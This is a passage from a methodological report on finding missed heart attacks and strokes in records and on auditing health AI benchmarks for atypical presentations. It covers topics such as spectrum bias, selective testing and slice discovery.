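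For collecting test cases, looking back is also much less work. It turned up one probable miss for every 77 admissions, while looking forward turned up one for every 640 visits. The forward search has a different use, because it also yields patients with the same symptoms who did not have a heart attack. (Many of them never had the tests that would prove it, a problem that the next section takes up.)

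The 1.3% is similar to the results described earlier. Pope and colleagues found 2.1% when they followed up patients whom doctors had sent home, and the records from nine states gave 0.9% over a single week. Kwok and Mallen quote a much wider range, 0.5% to 17%, in *Missed acute myocardial infarction*. However, the 17% comes from a Malaysian hospital where patients missed out on clot-dissolving treatment, which can happen even when the diagnosis is right.

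Kwok and Mallen also warn that a second visit does not prove a mistake at the first. The patient may have come about something else. Or she may have had unstable angina at the first visit and a heart attack only later, so no test that day could have shown dead heart muscle. (Sending her home could still have been a mistake, since unstable angina is dangerous too.) A physician therefore has to read each file before an evaluator can use it as an example of a missed heart attack.

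### Strokes that doctors took for dizziness

Stroke is a useful second case because doctors miss it more often. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) studied 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states in 2009. In the 30 days before admission, they found 28,248 emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The expected figures below are that total multiplied by each diagnosis's share of all emergency visits that ended this way.

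| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Observed visits | Expected visits | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 1,036 | 432 | 2.4 |
| Headache | 1,450 | 749 | 1.9 |
| Back problems | 677 | 864 | 0.8 |
| Abdominal pain | 647 | 1,251 | 0.5 |

Dizziness and headache together accounted for about 1,300 more visits than expected, and these visits clustered in the few days before the stroke admission. Visits for back and abdominal pain did not cluster. Their ratios are below 1 partly because doctors had already diagnosed a stroke or a related condition at 4,439 of the earlier visits, which reduces every other diagnosis's share of the total.

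Newman-Toker and colleagues classed 2,243 patients who had gone home with dizziness or headache as probable misses, 1.2% of all stroke admissions. Their upper limit of 12.7% counts nearly every earlier visit, whatever the diagnosis. That is certainly too high, because it includes about 1,000 visits for bruises and other superficial injuries. It also appears to include 1,339 visits at which doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage that often comes before a stroke, and so had recognised a problem in the brain's blood supply. The 1.2% figure is probably too low, because some of the visits with other diagnoses also clustered before the admission.

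Probable misses were most common among young patients, at 4.0% of stroke patients aged 18 to 44 compared with 0.6% of those aged 75 and over. Men had 25% lower odds of a miss than women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian patients had odds 18% to 30% higher than white patients. Some of these differences may reflect which patients have strokes with dizziness or headache, since the study counted only misses of that kind. The department's admission rate had a larger effect than any patient characteristic. On days when a department admitted an unusually small share of its patients, the odds of a miss were more than six times those on days when it admitted the largest share.

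A test set for stroke should therefore include a dizzy patient of 40 as well as one of 80. The evaluator also needs to know how the hospital ruled a stroke in or out. Seetge and Tarnutzer (2026) report in *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* that a plain CT scan detects 7% to 28.5% of strokes in patients with dizziness or vertigo (a sense of spinning), while an MRI detects about 80%. A record that shows only a normal scan is poor evidence that a dizzy patient had no stroke, especially when the scan was a CT.

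### The dispute over the 2022 review

Newman-Toker and colleagues reviewed 279 studies for the US government in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They estimate that emergency departments miss 17% of strokes, compared with 1.5% of heart attacks. When the patient has dizziness or vertigo, doctors initially miss 40% of strokes, and the odds of a miss are 14 times those for a patient with motor symptoms, such as a weak arm. This odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk because misses are common among patients with dizziness. It implies a miss rate of about 4.5% for patients with motor symptoms, so the risk with dizziness is roughly nine times as high.

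The 17% and the 1.2% from the 2014 study are hard to compare because the lower figure covers only patients who went home with dizziness or headache and were later admitted to a hospital. Other studies count every stroke that doctors first mistook for something else, including those they correctly diagnosed before the patient left. Seetge and Tarnutzer cite one such study of 465 patients, in which the first diagnosis was wrong for 37% of strokes at the back of the brain and 16% of those at the front.

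The review also estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of all their patients and that about 250,000 Americans a year die as a result. Nine organisations of emergency physicians, including the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), objected in ACEP's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They made four main points:

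- The review misunderstands emergency medicine. A physician who rules out the immediate dangers and writes "chest pain" on the form has given a preliminary diagnosis, and a more exact one from another doctor later does not make it wrong.
- The overall error rate comes from hospitals in Spain and Switzerland, where emergency physicians train differently from those in the United States.
- The estimate of deaths comes from a small Canadian study in which a single patient died.
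- Malpractice claims cannot show how often errors happen or what causes them.

The third objection is very strong. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the statistical uncertainty around that one death gives a range of 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The review called this interval "implausibly wide" and presented its own, much narrower range. Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic errors, accused the review of cherry-picking. Mark Graber, one of its peer reviewers, thought the review had been honest about its methods and blamed the shortage of good studies.

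In reply, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) wrote that they had not meant to criticise emergency physicians, and that error rates in other parts of medicine are similar. They agreed that the literature is imperfect and that some criticisms were fair, but left questions about method to a later document. They still argued that the large differences between diseases, symptoms, groups of patients and hospitals show room for improvement.

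The figures for dizziness matter more to an evaluator than the national totals, but critics attacked both. An opinion article in ACEP Now (2023) traces the review's estimate of missed strokes among dizzy patients to 46 emergency cases in one Texas county from 2000 to 2003. It contrasts those cases with studies of more than 40,000 patients, in which only 0.18% had a stroke diagnosis within 30 days.

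The small sample is a weakness, but the 0.18% does not contradict the 40%, because the first is a look-forward rate and the second is the share of strokes that doctors miss. Suppose 1,000 dizzy people come to an emergency department and 40 of them are having a stroke or a TIA, which is within the range that Seetge and Tarnutzer report for strokes. If doctors miss 40% of these, they miss 16. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20% of patients with a TIA or minor stroke have a major stroke within 90 days. So at most about three of the 16 would come back with a major stroke, or 0.3% of the 1,000. That is close enough to 0.18% over 30 days for both figures to be roughly right.

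Other studies support the main finding about dizziness. In a prospective study of 115 strokes in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, doctors missed 34% at first, most often mistaking them for an inner ear problem. The exact miss rate for dizzy patients is uncertain, but doctors almost certainly miss strokes more often when dizziness is the main symptom.

The physicians' first objection fits the earlier point that a reference answer should require the right action, not the exact diagnosis. An evaluator looking for missed cases in records should likewise check whether the department took the danger seriously.

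### Patients the method cannot find

SPADE finds patients who went home, got worse, and reached a hospital that shares its records. Many missed patients do not fit that description.

Some patients die before anyone corrects the diagnosis. Without death records, researchers can't distinguish a woman who went home with an undiagnosed heart attack and died in bed from one who recovered from a chest infection. Liberman and Newman-Toker describe an analysis of more than 10 million emergency visits that used death records to count patients who died within a week of going home.

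Other patients recover or never seek help again. By the estimate above, at least four out of five patients with a missed TIA or minor stroke will not have a major stroke in the next three months, so SPADE counts only a small share of the mistakes. Heart attacks may differ, but SPADE also doesn't count a patient who survives one at home without treatment.

Patients may also go to a different hospital the second time. In one study of five health systems, 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to a different system. Among patients with a missed brain haemorrhage, 37% went to another hospital. Perhaps people who think a hospital misdiagnosed them are less willing to return to it. Records from a region or an insurer reduce this problem, and it probably affected the study by Sharp and colleagues less than it would affect a single-hospital study.

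For atypical cases, the most serious gap is the choice of symptom. Most of these studies lack a record of what the patient complained of, so they use the diagnosis that the doctor recorded at the end of the visit. As in the nine-state analysis, the 80-year-old woman drops out of the count if the doctor wrote "chest infection". Her visit would be among the roughly 2,300 of the 2,874 that Sharp and colleagues set aside. The search therefore tends to leave out the patients for whom a doctor found a convincing but wrong explanation.

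An evaluator can recover some missed cases by searching the complaints that nurses recorded when patients arrived, if the hospital stores them. The evaluator can also test every diagnosis, including those that seem unrelated to the heart, for clustering in the days before admission. A diagnosis that clusters is worth a closer look, even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

*The data of diagnostic error* (Dhaliwal and Shojania, 2018) adds that SPADE misses mistakes that doctors correct during a single hospital stay. It describes the method as promising but not ready for comparing hospitals. Liberman and Newman-Toker themselves acknowledge that nobody had checked it against an independent standard. Newman-Toker also co-wrote the California study, the 2014 stroke study and the 2022 review, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. But an evaluator who only needs examples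 can tolerate more error than a regulator who ranks hospitals, because a physician will read every file before it goes into the test.

### Other sources of missed cases

Reading patient files is the oldest alternative. A reviewer can judge what a doctor could have recognised at the time, which billing codes do not show. But Liberman and Newman-Toker point out that reviewers often disagree, and that those who know the outcome tend to find the mistake obvious. The files are also incomplete. A doctor who never considered a heart problem may not have asked about chest pressure, so the file lacks the detail that would reveal the missed diagnosis.

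Reviewers can save time by using software to select files, such as those of patients who return unexpectedly, but the software also flags many cases in which nothing went wrong. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes using a language model to extract the diagnoses from each file, then using SPADE to discard return visits not plausibly related to the earlier symptoms. This would also be a sensible way to build a test set, provided that the language model is not the system being tested. Otherwise, the system's own errors could determine which cases it is tested on.

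Malpractice claims describe what happened in detail, but they come from patients who suffered serious harm and had a good chance of winning money. An 80-year-old with no earnings to lose is probably less likely to appear in them than a 45-year-old parent. Early research on diagnostic errors relied heavily on closed claims and on cases from hospitals' own quality reviews, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that both lean towards the more harmful errors. Researchers also cannot calculate an error rate from claims, which do not show how many similar patients doctors diagnosed correctly.

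Autopsies and scans can reveal heart attacks that no doctor diagnosed. An autopsy is done only if somebody requests one. Scanning a random sample of the population finds old scars in the heart muscle of people who survived. Neither source depends on the patient having sought help, so many of the heart attacks they reveal are not missed diagnoses, because the person never saw a doctor about them. A scar also does not show what the symptoms were, so researchers can write a vignette from it only if an earlier visit is on record.

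| Source | Cases it over-collects | Cases it under-collects |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Patients who soon got worse and returned, plus some coincidences | Deaths at home, mild cases, patients with an unexpected first diagnosis |
| Review of patient files | Well-documented visits, and mistakes that look obvious in hindsight | Visits at which the doctor never recorded the decisive symptom |
| Malpractice claims | Severe harm with a good prospect of payment | Patients who recovered, and probably the very old |
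| Autopsy | Deaths that doctors found puzzling enough to investigate | Survivors, and deaths that seemed to need no explanation |
| Scans of a population sample | Heart attacks with few or no symptoms | People who died before the scan or were too ill to attend |

For most test sets, the best starting point is a SPADE search of regional records that include deaths, followed by a physician's review of each file. Claims can add severe cases with detailed histories. Autopsies and scans are more useful for estimating how many heart attacks the other sources miss.

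### Following up the advice of an AI system

The same linkage works when the first contact is with an AI system. Researchers could use it to measure how often the system misses heart attacks among real users, who may describe their symptoms less clearly than any vignette does. The Danish study of emergency calls described earlier used this approach for telephone advice, linking heart attack diagnoses to calls people had made in the previous 24 hours.

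An insurer that offers its members an AI adviser and also pays their hospital bills is well placed to find cases the adviser missed. It could identify every member who was admitted with a heart attack, or whose death a heart attack may have caused, and then check for conversations with the adviser in the previous 30 days. The share of those conversations in which the adviser recommended staying at home or waiting for a routine appointment approximates its miss rate among people who consulted it.

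The insurer would then look forward, counting heart attacks over the next 30 days among all members with chest pain, breathlessness or unusual fatigue whom the system had told to stay at home. It would subtract the number expected from the rate among members of the same age and sex who had asked about something unrelated, such as a rash. At the rate Sharp and colleagues found, the insurer would need about 32,000 conversations to find 50 heart attacks. People who consult an app are probably at lower risk than people who go to an emergency department, so it would need more conversations than that.

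Such a study would avoid one of SPADE's main weaknesses. The transcript contains the person's own description of the symptoms, so researchers don't have to guess them from a doctor's final diagnosis. They could find the 80-year-old woman even if the system had told her she had a chest infection.

It would also bring new difficulties. Someone may ignore the advice, go to hospital an hour later and receive the right diagnosis. The system still missed that heart attack, so researchers should classify each conversation by the advice given, whatever the person did next. Someone else may be asking on behalf of a parent, whose hospital records are under a different name. If people use a general chatbot anonymously, researchers can't link their conversations to hospital records unless they agree to provide a link.

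By the time enough heart attacks have accumulated, the developer may also have replaced the system. Researchers can test the new version on the old transcripts, but only up to the point where it would have asked a different question. The transcripts of missed heart attacks would still be valuable for the next test set, because they record how patients described an attack before anyone knew what it was.

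## Checking which presentations an existing test set lacks

Evaluators usually start with a published benchmark or a developer's own test set. Before they collect new cases, they need to know which easily missed presentations it already contains. Even a carefully built set may contain very few, because builders who want clean data choose patients whose diagnosis is beyond doubt or who had the definitive test, and both choices remove atypical cases. Any that remain are hard to find if every case of the disease has the same label.

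### Clear-cut patients and healthy controls

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 100 patients from its cardiac ward and 100 healthy volunteers. Nearly all the ward patients arrived with crushing chest pain, and the volunteers have no symptoms, so the system will score very well. But the test includes neither a breathless 80-year-old woman with a heart attack nor one with a chest infection, and telling those two apart is the hard part of the job. This is spectrum bias, in which an accuracy estimate is wrong because the mix of patients in the test differs from the mix the system will be used on.

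In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued that a study of a diagnostic test needs a broad range of patients both with and without the disease. Otherwise the study will overstate how well the test confirms the disease and rules it out. One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release. Doctors had welcomed the test at first but later found it disappointing.

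Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. A pregnancy test, for example, would do very well in an antenatal clinic because few women there are in the first weeks of pregnancy. Most are either well into a pregnancy or accompanying a friend. They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. When the infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity to 92%, so the test misses 28% of infections instead of 3%.

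Published evaluations show a smaller but still serious effect. Researchers compared 218 evaluations of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was three times as high in evaluations that compared diagnosed patients with a separate control group as in those that used ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). At that rate, a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80% would appear to have about 87% of each, and would seem to miss 13% of cases instead of 20%. A later comparison of 487 studies found that the ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies of severe cases and healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.

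The mix of patients can also make a system look worse than it is. In the later comparison, studies that recruited patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported lower accuracy than studies that recruited by symptoms. A test set of only puzzling cases would understate how well a system does in ordinary use, which is another reason to report each stratum separately.

### Patients whom nobody tested

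Test set builders also want a firm diagnosis for every case, so they tend to keep patients who had the definitive test. But doctors order that test only when they suspect the disease, so the patients they did not suspect have no reliable label, a problem known as selective testing.

Suppose 500 people come to a hospital with a heart attack, 100 of them without chest pain. Doctors test 95% of those with pain and half of those without. The records will then show 430 confirmed heart attacks, 12% of them without chest pain, when the true share is 20%. The other 70 patients leave with some other diagnosis. If the test set's builder draws "healthy" cases from everyone without a recorded heart attack, some of those 70 may be wrongly labeled healthy.

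In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined how often doctors fail to order catheterisation or a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, for patients who need one. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine learning model to predict which tested patients would need treatment for a blocked artery, using up to 16,405 facts on record when the patient arrived. Among tested patients whose visits were held back from training, 1% of those in the lowest tenth by predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Yet doctors had tested only 38.3% of all patients in the highest of five risk bands.

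This does not prove that the doctors were wrong, because they had seen the patients and the model had not. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that 2,738 of the untested high-risk patients would have tested positive, ten times the 266 positive results that doctors actually obtained in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that implausible. When they added ECG tracings to the model, for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. They therefore did not fill in the missing labels with predictions, and looked for other evidence of missed heart attacks:

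- **Later events.** They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage in the 30 days after the visit. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%. Among the two highest-risk groups out of ten it was 8.3%, when guidelines call for considering a test at 2%.
- **Signs of suspicion.** Some doctors might have recognised the danger but judged the patient too frail for treatment. Such a doctor would still have ordered an ECG or a troponin test, which are cheap and safe. So they removed everyone who had an ECG, and 4.3% of the remaining high-risk patients still had one of these events. When they instead removed everyone who had a troponin test, the figure was 6.6%.
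- **Differences between shifts.** Some emergency shifts order more tests than others, and patients do not choose their shift. Over the following year, high-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most had a death rate about 2.5 percentage points lower than those who arrived on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. Patients as a whole gained nothing measurable.

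The patients whom doctors overlooked were mostly those without the expected symptoms. At the same predicted risk, a patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than one without it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a second model that used only the symptoms most characteristic of a heart attack. Of the high-risk untested patients, 99.4% came from the fifth of patients whose risk this model underestimated most. They treat this analysis as exploratory, and the second model used only nine symptoms. Doctors tested women and older patients slightly more often than their predicted risk warranted, so in this hospital the overlooked patients differed from others more in their symptoms than in their age or sex.

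The main results come from one hospital, although insurance claims from 4.4 million Medicare visits showed a similar pattern. The hospital data also leave out everyone in nursing home care and everyone aged 80 or over, so the 80-year-old woman would not have been in the study.

Anyone building a test set should count an untested patient as unknown, not healthy, until they have checked the patient's records for the following month. A month without heart trouble or death makes a missed heart attack unlikely but does not rule out a small one. They should not use a model's prediction in place of the missing diagnosis, especially a prediction by the system under test.

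### Subgroups hidden inside one label

Even when a test set contains atypical cases, an evaluator cannot pick them out if they are labeled only "heart attack". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification. Their program for collapsed lungs, mentioned earlier, scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. The score is the probability that the program rates a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

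They tried several ways of finding such subgroups. A specialist can list the important ones in advance and label every test case accordingly, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. This gives reliable figures for every subgroup on the list but misses any the specialist did not think of. A specialist can also look through the program's mistakes for a pattern, which is how they noticed the drains. That takes less labour, but a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to reveal a pattern.

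Finally, they used a clustering algorithm to group the images by the features the program had computed from them. This worked for the collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On a set of limb X-rays, the clusters did not usefully separate the known subgroups.

Researchers have since developed many more of these methods, which they call slice discovery. *CASPER* (2026) describes two of them. Domino groups cases that resemble each other and lead to similar errors, then picks the phrase that best describes each group from a list of candidates. SliceTeller searches recorded facts about the cases for combinations that often occur with errors. For text, *AIA²* (2026) argues for grouping cases by both their meaning and the model's behaviour, because grouping by meaning alone ignores the model's mistakes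 and grouping by behaviour alone puts together cases that have nothing else in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first identify concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a mole, and then base the diagnosis on them. An evaluator can trace a group of errors to the concept that caused it, but only in models built this way.

These methods can find groups that nobody has recorded, which is useful because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, the failures that matter to patients do not always line up with the data developers have. However, developers train image models to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that methods that cluster a model's internal features can therefore miss failures, because those features may no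 longer contain the difference that causes the errors.

Anyone who searches enough groups will find one with a high error rate by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check for this. For each property of the test cases, they compare the error rates of cases with and without it, then shuffle the property at random among the cases to see how large a difference luck can produce. They report a pattern only if the difference is larger than that and the pattern appears again in a second set of cases.

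They first tried the check on 160 questions about linked tables, some deliberately made harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others, and the check confirmed the difference. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the 48 properties they examined. This was weak evidence that the errors had no pattern, because in simulations with 55 to 80 cases in each half of the data, the check confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points, or 46 in the smallest sample, to be confirmed in 80% of simulations. The simulations assumed that the model gets 40% of ordinary cases wrong, and a rise from 2% to 20%, as in the running example, would be easier to detect. A standard statistical correction for multiple comparisons did about as well on the real data and raised fewer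 false alarms.

This is a strong argument for taking strata from research on missed diagnoses. An evaluator who names eight strata before the test makes eight comparisons, while a search may make hundreds. Searching afterwards is still worthwhile because it can suggest strata for the next test set, but it can only sort the cases already in the current one. If a test set contains no heart attacks without chest pain, the system makes no errors on such cases, so no search will show that they are missing.

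### What six health benchmarks contain

Finding out which presentations a test set lacks requires counting. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) did this for six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. They started with 20,034 questions and removed those that seemed to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707. They then described each question in 16 fields, including the patient's age group, the medical topic, the question's purpose and how risky the situation sounded.

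Only 4.6% of the questions concerned adults aged 65 or over, and 72.7% were low-risk. The breakdown by benchmark is worse than the totals suggest:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Questions | About adults 65 or over | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Web searches | 3,173 | 2 | 97.5% |
| MashQA | Web searches | 3,490 | 13 | 98.6% |
| MedRedQA | Posts in a medical forum | 5,081 | 117 | 32.3% |
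| HealthBench | Simulated conversations | 3,692 | 70 | 58.5% |
| Two Fitbit sets | Invented cases with data from wearable devices | 3,271 | 659 | 100% |
| All | | 18,707 | 861 | 72.7% |

More than three quarters of the questions about older adults come from the Fitbit sets and deal with sleep or fitness. These 659 questions come from only 189 cases, because Rajkomar and colleagues split each case into three or five questions, so they are less varied than 659 separate cases would be. Without the Fitbit sets, 202 of 15,436 questions (1.3%) are about older adults. In the whole collection, 150 questions are about chest pain and 125 are about shortness of breath.

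Older people may have asked more than 4.6% of the questions, because a short web search rarely mentions an age, and Rajkomar and colleagues put questions without one in the general adult category. Those questions still can't be used to test whether a system would take a patient's age into account, because the system doesn't know the age.

GPT-5.2 assigned the tags, except in the Fitbit sets, where a simple program did. To check the tags, Rajkomar and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 independently tag 4,967 HealthBench questions. The two models agreed on 90% of tags overall and 98.6% of age-group tags. Two physicians also reviewed 80 questions and considered about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable. They reviewed only the tags for risk, purpose and topic, not age group, and judging existing tags is easier than assigning them from scratch.

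High agreement can be misleading when almost every case gets the same tag. For whether a question needed clarification, the two models agreed on 92.8% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.17. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Chance agreement will also be high for a tag such as "heart attack without chest pain", which applies to very few cases. A physician should therefore read every case that gets a rare tag, along with a random sample of the rest. Simple keyword rules need even more checking. The program that tagged the Fitbit sets recorded obesity and a breathing disorder in all 1,750 fitness questions, and Rajkomar and colleagues had to discard that field.

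According to the paper, the audit shows where the benchmarks provide little or no evidence, not that AI systems do worse there. A system might handle older patients well, but these benchmarks provide little evidence that it does. The paper's comparison with real patients is also loose. For instance, chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices but 5.5% of the benchmark questions. People may well ask a chatbot about different things from those they take to a doctor, so the right share for a consumer test is probably neither figure.

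A more basic limit for atypical presentations is that none of the audit's fields records whether an expected symptom is absent. The tags therefore don't show whether any of the 125 questions about shortness of breath describe a heart attack without chest pain.

### Representative cases and atypical cases

One remedy is to sample real cases in proportion to how often each presentation occurs. Kopka and Feufel include this step in their Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), a standard procedure for testing apps and chatbots that advise people where to seek care. The evaluator first defines who will use the system and for what decision, then draws real cases that match the mix of symptoms those users enter. Two panels of physicians agree on the reference answers. At least two people enter each case into the system, because the person typing can influence the result. The evaluator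 then reports accuracy overall and for each level of urgency.

A representative sample removes much of the spectrum bias in textbook vignettes and makes the overall score more accurate. It does not supply atypical cases, because presentations that are rare in practice are also rare in the sample. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 vignettes, a number they chose mainly because one person can manage it. If a presentation accounts for 1 in 100 consultations, a random sample of 45 has a 64% chance of containing no example of it (0.99^45).

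Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations, and suggest that the same sampling method could produce a separate set of atypical vignettes. SCARF already lets an evaluator restrict the population to one group of patients, so an evaluator could run it twice, once on a representative sample for the overall score and once on the groups whose diagnoses doctors tend to miss.

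### How to audit a test set

The audit itself needs no special software, and for a few hundred vignettes it may take two people several days:

1. List the strata, such as the eight combinations of age, sex, symptom and test result proposed earlier for heart attacks.
2. Tag every case. Record the patient's age and sex, the main symptom and the first test result. Then record each expected feature as present, absent or not mentioned.
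3. Count the cases in each cell, meaning each combination of tags and not each tag separately.
4. Compare each cell's share of the test set with its share among real patients.
5. Mark the cells that are empty or too small.

In step 2, "absent" and "not mentioned" are different. A vignette that reads "she is breathless and has no pain in her chest" describes a heart attack without chest pain. If it reads only "she is breathless", a system that can ask questions might ask about pain, and the evaluator has no answer to give. The taggers also need a written rule that pressure or tightness counts as chest pain, or they will repeat the mistake that probably inflated the American registry's figures. Hiding the diagnosis from them helps, since someone who knows it may read more into the symptoms. Recording how each diagnosis was reached is also useful, because a set in which every patient had been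 referred to a cardiologist probably reflects selective testing.

Suppose a test set contains 60 heart attack vignettes, and the evaluator has decided that each cell needs at least 20. (How to choose that number is a separate question, taken up later.) All the figures are invented:

| Cell | Cases | Share of test set | Share among patients | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75, chest pain | 42 | 70% | 60% | Enough |
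| Under 75, no chest pain | 1 | 2% | 12% | Too small |
| 75 or over, chest pain | 17 | 28% | 18% | Too small |
| 75 or over, no chest pain | 0 | 0% | 10% | Empty |

The test set has no vignette about a patient like the 80-year-old woman without pain, whether female or male. An audit that tagged only age and sex would still pass it, because patients aged 75 or over make up 28% of both the vignettes and real patients, and half of the vignettes could be about women.

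An evaluator who tags both age and chest pain can still miss a gap by counting them separately. Suppose 13 of the younger patients, rather than one, had no chest pain. The test set would then match real patients on age (28% aged 75 or over) and on chest pain (22% without it), but it would still include no patients aged 75 or over without chest pain.

The evaluator needs both the share and the count, as the third row shows. Older patients with chest pain are over-represented in this test set, but 17 cases are still fewer than the evaluator wants for estimating a miss rate. Correct shares make the overall average meaningful, but estimating the miss rate for a single stratum requires enough cases in that stratum.

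The shares among real patients are uncertain (estimates for women without chest pain ranged from 7% to 42%), and selective testing tends to lower the figure in hospital records. An evaluator can try the lowest and highest plausible shares to see whether the marks change, though empty cells will remain empty at any share.

The harmless cases need the same table. For each stratum of heart attacks, the test set should include mimics, which are harmless cases that resemble those heart attacks. If the harmless cases are all sprained ankles and colds, a system can send every breathless patient to hospital and still appear to have excellent specificity.

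## Obtaining atypical cases: records, case reports, expert writing and simulation

An audit gives the evaluator a list of the types of case to add, such as heart attacks without chest pain in patients over 75. These cases can come from hospital records, published case reports, expert writers or simulation programs. Another source is online posts in which people describe their own symptoms. The wording of these posts is realistic, but they lack a confirmed diagnosis.

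| Source | Realism | Certainty of the diagnosis | Cost | Privacy risk | Chance that the model saw the case in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | High | High after an admission, low for patients sent home | High | High | Low |
| Case reports | Real patients, tidied for publication | Usually high | Low | Low | High |
| Online posts | High, especially the wording | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
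| Expert writing | Depends on the writer | Certain, because the writer chooses it | Moderate to high | None | Low until publication |
| Simulation | Depends on the program's rules | Certain, because the program sets it | Low per case | None | Low |

### Hospital records

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. An AI system starts with the patient's history, requests tests one at a time and then names a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues tried ten models that anyone can download on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the patient had a heart attack or another condition that can kill quickly, and the models got 24% to 45% of those diagnoses clearly wrong. Four Chinese emergency physicians, working on translated cases, got 34% wrong, with individual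 rates from 26% to 50%.

Wu and colleagues class 1,887 of the 9,302 visits (20.3%) as atypical, meaning that the triage record gave a complaint such as breathlessness or weakness and a doctor later recorded chest pain as the main complaint. Dangerous conditions were slightly more common among these patients (18.8%) than among the rest (15.8%). But the set leaves out patients whose main complaint was never chest pain, so it would not include the 80-year-old woman.

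It also leaves out many of the patients whom doctors are likely to miss. It includes only people admitted to hospital, so it has nobody whom doctors wrongly sent home. Wu and colleagues also dropped 1,765 visits with no ECG recorded during the emergency stay, including 160 heart attacks. For 72% of those heart attacks, an ECG exists from some other time, so the records may have been linked incorrectly. But an ECG would also be likely to come late if nobody at first suspected a heart problem.

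*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) used the same database but included 49,440 patients who went home. For these patients, the reference answer is the emergency department's own diagnosis, so any heart attack the department missed is mislabeled. *MTDiag* also excluded everyone who arrived by ambulance, in order to select patients who might plausibly have consulted a chatbot instead. But 45% of the patients in the chest pain set came by ambulance, and some people consult a chatbot to decide whether to call an ambulance.

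Neither set can replace the linked search described earlier, which finds patients who went home and came back. But patient records come with conditions. Researchers who use MIMIC-IV must complete training and sign an agreement, and Chouayfati and colleagues write that researchers may process the data only where nobody keeps a copy. To test a commercial system on real records, an evaluator would need a similar guarantee from the developer that it won't keep the cases, which would also keep them out of the next model's training data.

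### Published case reports

A case report is a doctor's published account of a single patient. In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) turned 3,562 case reports, all published in one journal between 2012 and 2020, into test cases. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the final diagnosis and everything that happened after it. When they checked 35 cases by hand, five (14%) still named the diagnosis. After a second round of removal, they found no leaks in another 35 cases, but with a sample that small, up to about 8% of the set, or nearly 300 cases, could still contain leaks.

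The best model Perets and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, picked the right diagnosis from four options in 87.9% of cases. The result is old, and choosing from a list is easier than naming a diagnosis unaided. One of the model's errors shows that automatic extraction can produce a poor reference answer even when the original diagnosis is sound. The model diagnosed a 48-year-old woman with balantidiasis, a parasitic infection, and the researchers counted this as wrong because their reference answer was lupus with kidney disease. But the title of the original report names both conditions, so the model had correctly identified one of the two.

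CUPCase mixes rare diseases, common diseases with unusual presentations and unexpected responses to treatment, without separating them. Only about 4% of its cases are in cardiology. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a newer collection whose labels distinguish rare diseases, unprecedented presentations, atypical presentations and relatively standard cases. An evaluator could start with the cases labelled atypical.

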